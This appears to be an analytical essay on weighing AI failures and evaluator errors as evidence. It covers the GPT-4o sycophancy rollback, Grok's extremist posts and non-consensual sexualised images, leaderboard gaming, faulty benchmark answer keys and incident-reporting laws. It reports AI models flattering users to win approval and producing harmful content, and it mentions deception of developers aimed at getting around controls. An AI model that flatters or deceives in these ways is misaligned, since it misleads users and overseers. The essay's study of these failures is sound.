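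On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Over the weekend users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and reinforcing whatever they already felt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the problem on 27 April. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

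Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and it concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for. The model did well on the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI launched it based on these results and later called that the wrong decision.

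The trial could not easily have caught this problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then judged it by the same standard. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the trial. The testers were the only check that did not depend on users liking the answers, so OpenAI was wrong to give the testers' opinion the least weight when it disagreed with everything else.

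Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, so the GPT-4o update may have produced millions of bad answers. But those answers share a single cause, so a thousand screenshots of flattery are hardly more informative about OpenAI's release process than ten. The share of updates that failed is a better measure of that process than the share of answers. OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. An observer who initially considered every failure rate equally likely, and had seen four good updates before this one, should have raised the expected chance of a bad update from 17% to 29%.

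Even that estimate may be too low. Altman's post blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the flattery, which suggests the problem had been building up. If two of the five updates were bad, the estimate becomes 43%. With so few updates, the estimate depends heavily on how bad an update must be to count as a failure.

This was a failure of competence, specifically of care. OpenAI was more honest afterwards than it had to be. It disclosed its testers' doubts, which made the launch look worse and which outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise. It had been less open beforehand, when it did not announce the details of an update it expected to be subtle.

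OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the numbers looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give testers' opinions more weight, offer an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback, and announce even small updates. Outsiders can check whether it announces updates, but they can see the effect of the other changes only in later models.

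When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had dropped from 14.5% to under 6%. This first evidence was encouraging, but it came from the company's own test, and such prompts do not measure how common flattery is in ordinary use. The commercial temptation to flatter users also remained. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same launch, and so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

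The case should moderately lower trust in OpenAI's care in releasing models at the time, with a ratio of about three, because a company with good checks would probably have investigated the testers' doubts before launching. It should slightly raise trust in the company's openness after a failure. It is almost no evidence of what GPT-4o could do, since the same model family had behaved better a week earlier.

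### xAI's Grok, 2025 and 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X, so its failures are unusually easy to see. Counting scandals is therefore an unfair way to compare it with chatbots that answer in private. Comparing xAI's explanations with what happened next avoids this problem.

| Incident | xAI's explanation | Announced fix |
|---|---|---|
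| February 2025: instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | An employee changed the instructions without asking | xAI reversed the change |
| May 2025: Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Somebody made an unauthorised change and got around the review process | Stricter review, published instructions and a monitoring team working around the clock |
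| July 2025: Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | An update to code outside the language model made Grok echo extremist posts | xAI removed the code and redesigned the system |
| December 2025 and January 2026: Grok produced sexualised images of real people without their consent | Weak safeguards on image requests | Limits on who could make images and on editing pictures of real people |

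#### What a repeat proves about an explanation

A new failure can be evidence against an old explanation without proving it false. An employee may have bypassed xAI's review process in May. But xAI presented this as the problem to be solved, and its remedy, stricter review, would prevent a repeat only if unauthorised changes were the main danger. The harmful code in July came from an ordinary update, and the company did not claim that anyone had acted without permission.

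Suppose that after the May incident an observer thought it 60% likely that xAI's main weakness was unauthorised changes and 40% likely that the company generally released changes without enough testing. The chance of another serious failure in the next eight weeks might be 5% under the first explanation, with the new review in place, and 30% under the second. After the July incident, the observer should then have lowered the probability of the first explanation from 60% to 20%.

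The July incident also tested the monitoring team xAI had promised in May. By xAI's account, the faulty code was active for 16 hours. A team watching Grok around the clock should have noticed it praising Hitler much sooner, especially as users were sharing the posts widely. Either the team was not in place, it was not looking for this, or it lacked the authority to stop it. Any of these would make the May promise less reliable than it sounded.

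One of the May measures, publishing Grok's instructions, did help. In July, users and journalists could check part of xAI's story because they could see that the company had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and had then removed that instruction.

#### The image scandal and its repair

The image scandal is the only one of the four cases in which the failure rate can be estimated well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It estimated that about three million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. A few hours of testing before launch would have found a problem that affected most of the product's output.

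The immediate cause had little in common with the earlier incidents, because users were asking for these images and no employee had added a strange instruction. But in each case xAI released something to a large public and learned from public use how it would behave. Poor testing before release would explain all of the incidents, whereas treating each as a separate accident requires new bad luck every few months.

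X restricted image generation on 9 January 2026 and announced further limits the following week. Reuters then had reporters ask Grok to alter photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the picture did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round later that month. The drop could easily be due to chance. Chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Meta refused the same or very similar requests.

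Grok's public account on X had largely stopped producing such images by then. The reporters got theirs from the separate Grok chatbot, where other people could not see the results. A fix that works mainly where outsiders can see the results reduces visible mistakes much more than it reduces mistakes overall. This one did, however, spare people the harm of having such images posted publicly under their own photographs.

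This record doesn't settle whether xAI was dishonest. Its explanations, which it usually gave within a few days, may all have been true, though incomplete. But users or journalists revealed each failure, and xAI's fixes repeatedly addressed only part of the problem. The record supports trusting xAI's testing before release much less and its announced fixes moderately less. The next time xAI says it has solved a similar problem, an observer should wait for results from testers who can try the product everywhere it is available.

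## Case reports: evaluators whose own work was faulted

Waiting for outside testers helps only if the testers are right, and an evaluator's mistake can stay hidden much longer than a developer's. The owner of a deleted database finds out within hours. If an evaluator wrongly certifies a system, the error may go unnoticed until the system meets a situation the test left out, which could take years or never happen.

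A wrong entry in a test's answer key can change the marks of every system that takes the test, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer counts against only that chatbot. Evaluators also often need money, data or early access from the companies they judge, much as Arthur Andersen depended on fees from the clients it audited. So an evaluator's fault matters more if it affects many verdicts or helps someone the evaluator depends on.

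### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, created FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems that were unpublished so that models could not have seen them in training. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The public first learned that day that OpenAI had paid for the test, according to Fortune (2025).

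The next month a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and most had believed that only Epoch would use their work. Epoch AI wrote in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the questions.

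This access casts doubt on OpenAI's scores. A company that has the solutions can train a model on them or, less blatantly, use them to choose which of several versions to release. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said, in a comment quoted by The Decoder, that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on the 50 problems. OpenAI's access gives no reason to doubt other companies' scores, except in comparisons with OpenAI's.

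Fifty problems are enough to reveal a badly inflated score. If o3's true success rate on such problems were 25%, it would have a 9% chance of solving eight or fewer of the 50, compared with 94% if its true rate were 10%. A score inflated only from 20% to 25% could easily go unnoticed.

Results on the 50 problems could not settle the complaint about disclosure, because the mathematicians would still have worked without knowing who would own the problems. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That is a fair defence of Epoch's silence towards the public. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company, asked before launching the test in November 2024, and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score. But by Epoch's own account, the contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company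 was paying. The contract also doesn't explain why Epoch disclosed the funding in December but didn't disclose OpenAI's ownership and access until January.

Epoch conceded that it should have communicated more systematically and openly. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information with each test. It also accepted another commission from OpenAI for harder problems, so it still depended on OpenAI, but the relationship was now public.

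The episode is moderate evidence that Epoch was careless about disclosing who was paying, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps three, but almost no evidence that it grades answers incorrectly.

### LMArena and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

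In April 2025 Meta submitted to LMArena a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned to please human voters, and released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). The rules did not expressly forbid customised entries, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental", as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

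Meta was responsible for the entry and LMArena for a rule that allowed it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its rules and tested the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o, according to AI News. This was a good repair because it gave readers the score they thought they had been seeing.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made a broader criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which analysed two million of the Arena's comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately before releasing Llama 4. Google had tested ten and Amazon seven, according to The Decoder's count from the paper. A company could then publish only its best result. Some of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, a smaller developer with its own models in the ranking.

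To show that this can inflate scores, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. It scored 1,052 under one name and 1,069 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the difference is only noise, because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because noise can raise the score of a company that can pick its best result.

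The disagreement is about the size of the gain. With margins like these, the highest of 27 entries from equally good models would score about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to a predicted 53% win rate against an equally good rival. More votes shrink the margins. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

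Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, but the figures are inconsistent. In one passage, testing ten versions gains about 100 points, while in another, testing 20 gains about 50. Under the same assumptions, testing more versions cannot produce a smaller gain. LMArena is also right that the result depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose.

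If the versions really do differ, picking the best one is not luck, and LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. Users benefit if the answers that Arena voters prefer also help people elsewhere. Singh and colleagues have some evidence that they may not. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test with similar questions, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that an AI model, not people, judged that test. This makes the size of the gain uncertain, but the concern remains that companies can improve their rank without improving much else. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had shared about 30%.

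LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any developer could enter as many versions as its system could handle, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future policy would state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear. Cohere's researchers had learned of the practice only after asking why their own model appeared so rarely.

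For companies that had tested more than ten models at once, LMArena also promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. This corrects for luck but not for tuning, so readers should trust close positions in the ranking moderately less. They have much less reason to doubt a lead of 100 points, provided the leading model is the one the public can use.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

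*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions from experts in many fields. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents to search the scientific literature, later audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus about four percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer fully.

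The organisers responded by running their own check, which they added to the paper. Phan and colleagues put the rate of disagreement among experts at 18% for a similar set of questions, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counts as disagreement. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for calling an answer wrong. The audits left out subjects such as mathematics, so neither figure covers the whole exam.

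The organisers kept only questions that leading AI models had failed, which probably made the problem worse. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong official answers. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those remain. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones stay in too, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. This filter alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%.

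In a comparison of two later models, such errors are close to random. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer loses a mark, no matter who developed the model. The next table assumes that a model almost never gives the same wrong answer as the key.

| | No wrong answers in the key | 18% wrong | 29% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's score | 50% | 41% | 36% |
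| Weaker model's score | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Gap in percentage points | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions needed to detect the gap | 1× | 1.4× | 1.75× |

The stronger model still comes first, but the errors narrow the gap, so a tester needs more questions to be sure the gap is real. The errors favour neither developer, but they make AI models in general look worse than they are, which matters to anyone who reads 41% as the share of expert questions a model can answer. If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model should score about 82%, and a much higher score would suggest that the model had access to the answer key.

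FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. Checking whether two models rank in the same order on this set as on the original exam is more useful than discarding every score from the original. The audit is strong evidence that the organisers checked these answers too lightly, but it is very weak evidence that they wanted a particular company to win.

### Election answers from seven chatbots

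Before the November 2026 US midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products. Its founder reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

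When the American broadcaster NPR covered the results, Anthropic objected that the testers had done some of their testing through an API, the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own products. Some of the safeguards on Claude's website might not have been active there. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's answers from the two interfaces internally and found them similar, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) recounts.

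The objection is plausible in principle. Experts who tested chatbots for the 2024 election also used developer interfaces, and warned in the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024) that the answers can differ from those on the web. Anthropic had said before the dispute that its released models run with extra monitoring and standing instructions, so it did not invent the distinction as an excuse. But it described those measures as protection against election-related abuse, which is a different task from giving the correct registration deadline.

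How much to blame the model and how much to blame the test depends on how likely each fault was beforehand. Suppose an observer saw a 20% chance that Claude gets about a third of voting questions wrong in ordinary use, and a 5% chance that this test would make Claude look that bad if it were more accurate than that. The prior probabilities of the two explanations are then 20% and 4% (5% of the remaining 80%), so after the result the observer should put about 83% of the blame on Claude and 17% on the test. Someone who trusted Claude more, and saw only a 5% chance that it was so inaccurate, should divide the blame almost equally.

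The testers' reply should shift some of the blame back to Claude. If testers are three times as likely to report similar answers when the answers really are similar as when they aren't, the first observer's 83% rises to 94% and the second's 51% rises to 76%. Publishing the paired answers would allow a much larger shift. On 200 questions, error rates of one in three on one interface and one in ten on the other would produce about 67 and 20 mistakes, a difference neither side could attribute to chance. Anthropic could run this comparison as easily as the testers could.

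Another test supports the finding that chatbots make such errors, but it does not confirm the exact rate for Claude. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides from six chatbots. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

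Timing is a separate difficulty. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it would add official voting information to Claude, according to The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). An answer collected earlier that month could accurately show how Claude responded that day but not what it would tell someone voting in November.

### Do the errors favour the client?

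An evaluator's errors may tend to help a paying client, just as a developer's errors may tend to make the developer look better. If the evaluator is unbiased, ten errors can help or hurt the client in 1,024 equally likely combinations. At least nine errors help the client in 11 of these (one where all ten do, and ten where exactly nine do), so chance alone would produce this result about 1% of the time.

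The last column of this table shows how often the same test would detect a biased evaluator, defined here as one whose errors favour the client 80% of the time.

| Errors on record | Errors that favour the client | Chance if unbiased | Chance if biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 or more | 1% | 38% |
| 30 | 22 or more | 1% | 87% |

A single error in the client's favour has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 as evidence of bias, so it should barely change anyone's mind. Epoch's late disclosure suited OpenAI, but one such case cannot show that Epoch favours OpenAI. If exactly nine out of ten errors favoured the client, the ratio would be about 27. Ten errors are still too few to clear an evaluator, because most biased evaluators would make fewer than nine in the client's favour.

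As with other failures, errors that share a cause count as one. Among 20 unbiased evaluators with ten errors each, there is about a 19% chance that at least one has nine or more errors in its client's favour. An observer who finds such a record by searching through many should check whether the evaluator's next errors also mostly favour its client.

Clients also distort the record, because they will dispute results that hurt them and may say nothing about results that help. Suppose an evaluator makes 25 errors in a client's favour and ten against it. If the client reports all ten and outsiders find ten of the other 25, the public record shows ten errors each way. To count errors fairly, somebody has to recheck a random sample of verdicts, including those that favoured the client and those that didn't.

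The test works only if someone keeps a record of each evaluator's errors, including the ones it found itself, and notes whom each error favoured and who was paying the evaluator at the time. Collecting one error from each of ten evaluators would not help, because one evaluator's bias could cancel out another's.

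## Track records: what is kept and what should be

None of the main records of AI failures shows whether an evaluator's mistake helped a paying client, and few show how often a system worked properly. Their designers had other aims, such as warning the public about new kinds of harm or alerting officials to an emergency.

### Registers built from news reports

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection. According to Globaia, Stanford's 2026 AI Index counted 362 incidents in it for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns researchers not to present such counts as safety rates without a sound measure of how much people used the systems. The database's editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

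The editors' rules affect the count. They count a near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They usually count a chatbot's false answer only if it had a harmful consequence. These rules are sensible for a collection of harms, but they exclude most ordinary errors and most evidence that a safeguard worked. A company's total can also change without any new incident when editors merge two names for the same company.

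The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses language models to find AI incidents in the news. By early December 2026 it listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards, a hazard being an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Its software collects articles about each event for four days. The OECD says in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A scandal that returns to the news when a trial begins may therefore count twice.

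The OECD's monitor shows incidents as a share of AI news, which is the wrong denominator for judging safety. That share has fallen, but a wave of product launches that doubled the amount of AI news would halve it even if just as many people were harmed.

Many recorded incidents are not developers' mistakes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 57% of the incidents from 2025 to malicious actors, such as people who use AI for fraud. A successful fraud may reveal a weak safeguard, or the tool may have done only what any similar tool would do.

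### Reports that the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

The definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy a billion dollars of property. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception makes such a catastrophe materially more likely.

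A report must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say how often the model had run without trouble, what caused the incident, who found it, or which version was running. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce an annual summary without company names.

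Confidentiality has one advantage, which is that it gives developers more reason to report incidents. A large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million. If the state discovers 30% of hidden incidents, the expected penalty for hiding one is at most $300,000. A confidential report may well cost the developer less than that, but a public one could cost far more in lost business.

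The narrow definition has already kept one major incident out of the record. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The committee's chair said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. If California's first summary lists no incidents, that will be very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

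In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues urged California in *Trust but Verify* to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the state proposed wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines an incident nearly as California does but gives developers only 72 hours to report one. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office may write rules that require more information after an incident, so it could add the missing details without a new law. The office's anonymised summaries begin in January 2028.

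The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has published a form for this and said that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than California's. It includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, though DLA Piper (2025) reports industry complaints that the terms are vague.

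Article 73 sets the reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants. An amendment in July 2026 postponed many of the rules on these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not list Article 73 among the postponed sections, but it does list the test for which systems are high-risk, so authorities will probably receive few Article 73 reports before the new dates.

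Automated vehicles have the most detailed public record. In 2021 NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and some driver-assistance systems. It relaxed parts of the order in 2025. NHTSA publishes the crashes by company, including those that other drivers caused, but the order does not require companies to include their mileage. Readers can calculate crash rates only if the companies publish their mileage or another authority collects it.

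| Record | What it covers | Who sees individual entries | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm and near harm in public sources | Anyone | None |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Anyone | Share of AI news |
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths, injuries, catastrophes, dangerous deception | Government | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Government | None specified |
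| EU, powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Government | None specified |
| EU, high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027 | Serious incidents | Government | None specified |
| US crash order, since 2021 | Crashes of automated vehicles | Anyone, with some details withheld | None |

### Lists of one's own mistakes

Some organisations publish their own failures. OpenAI publishes notes on the manuscripts it has withdrawn or revised, so anyone who has used a result can check whether it still stands. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, has for many years kept a public page listing its mistakes and what it did about them. One entry describes how its founders promoted GiveWell online in 2007 without disclosing their connection to it.

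Other people had already exposed that episode, so GiveWell's decision to list it is weak evidence of openness. An entry about a spreadsheet error that no outsider had noticed is better evidence, because GiveWell could have corrected the error silently.

The number of mistakes on a developer's or evaluator's record means little by itself, since one that discloses its mistakes can look worse than one that hides them. Who found each mistake is more informative. If outside readers find one in ten of the mistakes that an evaluator's own staff miss, then for each mistake they find, there are on average about nine others that they haven't found.

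| | Evaluator with a long list | Evaluator with a short list |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the original reports | 85 | 60 |
| Mistakes its own staff found | 35 | 0 |
| Mistakes outsiders found | 5 | 6 |
| **Mistakes on the list** | **40** | **6** |
| Mistakes nobody has found | 45 | 54 |

The evaluator with the long list originally made more mistakes than the other, but its reports now contain fewer. Someone who relies on old reports should slightly prefer it. A client who will act on a new report before anyone rechecks it has some reason to prefer the other evaluator.

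Readers see only the mistakes on an evaluator's list, so they also need to know how thoroughly outsiders looked for mistakes. If the list suddenly stops growing while the evaluator publishes as much as before, that is a warning sign, because few organisations stop making mistakes.

### Filling in a better record

A more useful record would include how many opportunities for failure there were and, for each failure, its severity, its cause, who found it, how long disclosure took, the product version, and whether the fix worked or the failure returned. An evaluator's record would also include the direction of each error.

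Suppose an AI agent that handles invoices for small businesses pays 40 of them twice. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer tests its products poorly. The reader has seen only the headline and considers such news twice as likely if testing is poor, so the estimate rises to 33%. The reader then goes through the record.

| Field | Entry | Chance that testing is poor |
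|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 2 million invoices that month | 23% |
| Severity | $60,000 in extra payments, and one shop paid its staff late | 23% |
| Cause | The agent paid again if a bank took over 30 seconds to confirm | 56% |
| Who found it | A customer | 67% |
| Time to disclosure | The developer warned all customers within two days | 67% |
| Version | The flaw arrived in version 12, after 11 versions without a serious flaw | 44% |
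| Fix and repeat | An outside tester saw no double payments in 1,000 slow confirmations, and none occurred in the next three months | 44% |

The agent processed two million invoices and failed on one in 50,000. Even a well-tested product may fail occasionally at that volume, so the reader lowers the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.2.

The cause of the double payments reverses this. All 40 count as one failure of testing, but a slow bank is among the first things a competent tester would try. Suppose developers with poor testing let such an obvious flaw into 10% of their versions and other developers into 2%. The ratio is then 5 instead of 1.2. The cause also changes which invoices to count. If only 400 of them involved a slow confirmation, the agent failed on 10% of those. A business whose bank is often slow should stop using the agent until the developer fixes the flaw, whatever the business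 thinks of the developer.

If developers with poor testing find such flaws before their customers do 20% of the time, and other developers do so 50% of the time, a customer's discovery is evidence of poor testing with a likelihood ratio of 1.6. The 11 earlier versions count in the developer's favour because, at the assumed rates, a run of 11 without a serious flaw has a probability of 31% if testing is poor and 80% if it is not. A register of incidents would omit those versions.

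The remaining fields matter for other decisions. Severity affects how much compensation the developer owes, and quick disclosure slightly raises trust in its honesty. The outside test lowers the plausible failure rate on slow confirmations from around 10% to below 0.3%, so a customer can reasonably use the repaired agent while still doubting how well the developer will test version 13.

If an evaluator had certified version 12, its record should list that as a wrong pass that helped the client. A biased evaluator is 1.6 times as likely as an unbiased one to make such an error, so a reader who thought there was a 10% chance that the evaluator was biased should raise that to 15%.

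### Scoring forecasts

Evaluators could also publish probabilities before a model's release so that others can compare them with what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores zero.

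Suppose two evaluators forecast whether each of 20 models will have a serious failure within six months of release, and five models do. The bold evaluator gives 15 models a 5% chance of failure, and one of them fails. It gives the other five an 80% chance, and four of them fail. The cautious evaluator gives every model a 40% chance.

| | Bold evaluator | Cautious evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The failure that had a 5% forecast from the bold evaluator | 0.90 | 0.36 |
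| The other four failures | 0.04 each | 0.36 each |
| The model that had an 80% forecast but did not fail | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The other 14 models | 0.0025 each | 0.16 each |
| **Average (Brier score)** | **0.087** | **0.21** |

The bold evaluator's overall score is much better than the cautious evaluator's, although a journalist could embarrass it with the one model that failed after it had put the chance of failure at 5%. It gave that forecast for 15 models, so about one failure was to be expected. The cautious evaluator was never badly wrong about any model, yet it scored worse than the 0.19 it would have got by giving every model the average failure rate of 25%.

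The score also discourages evaluators from understating risk to please a developer. An evaluator that believes a model has a 20% chance of failing can expect a score of 0.16 if it publishes 20%, and a worse score of 0.18 if it publishes 5%.

Brier scores are much less useful for disasters. If none of 100 models causes one, an evaluator that always forecast 1% and one that always forecast 0.1% both score almost zero (0.0001 and 0.000001), though the first forecast ten times the risk. A good warning can also look wrong if the developer responds by repairing the model. Forecasts should therefore apply to the model as tested and lapse if the developer changes it. Comparisons are fair only when evaluators forecast the same models, since some models are much easier to predict than others.

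### Gaming, cost and old versions

Once customers use a record to rank developers, each developer has a reason to improve its record instead of its product. A developer that counts each step of a ten-step task as a separate task may cut its reported failure rate by about 90% without any change to the product. It can also classify serious failures as minor.

An outside auditor who reads a random sample of an AI agent's logs can estimate its failure rate without relying on what the developer chooses to report. The auditor has to define beforehand what counts as an occasion when the agent could fail. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a similar practice in aviation, where experts review departures from procedure during routine operations.

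Small organisations can fairly complain about the work involved. Filling in the fields might take two hours per error, so an evaluator with five staff and 30 errors a year would spend 60 hours, less than 1% of its working time. But finding the cause of one error can take weeks, so a small evaluator should be able to enter "unknown" for the cause of a minor error and investigate only serious ones. California limits its fines to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares small companies the fines but also leaves their failures harder to see.

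Old records can mislead after a new release. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a product with the same name is technically the same in 2026 as it was in 2022. Recording which version failed helps readers decide how much weight to give an old failure. But a developer could then distance itself from earlier failures by issuing a new version number after each scandal, so the record should group failures by developer as well as by version.

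### Protected reports of near misses

Penalties discourage reporting, and a public record can itself be a penalty. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because fear of a fine deters voluntary reports. They suggest policymakers may need separate systems for the two purposes.

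American aviation has a reporting system designed for learning. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA can still find that a person broke the rules, but it generally waives the penalty if the violation was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

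Mandatory reporting can also protect the people who report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a European aviation regulation that uses both mandatory and voluntary reports, treats reporters non-punitively, and removes identifying details. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73.

People who use aviation records also have some idea of how many reports are missing. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At that rate, a thousand reports would imply about 1,100 collisions. The AI registers provide no comparable figure, so their readers cannot make this correction.

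If protected reports of near misses omit names, outsiders cannot tell which developer was involved. Such reports may make AI safer without helping a customer choose between two companies. Near misses may be poor evidence for that choice anyway, since minor incidents did not predict an airline's death risk. They are more useful for finding causes, if somebody investigates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk.

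Anonymity is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few companies with a chatbot that a billion people use, so a detailed report could reveal which company filed it. It is probably best to have a confidential system for near misses and a public one, with names, for failures that cause harm. Filing a confidential report should not excuse a developer from telling the people it has harmed.

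### Who could hold and check the records

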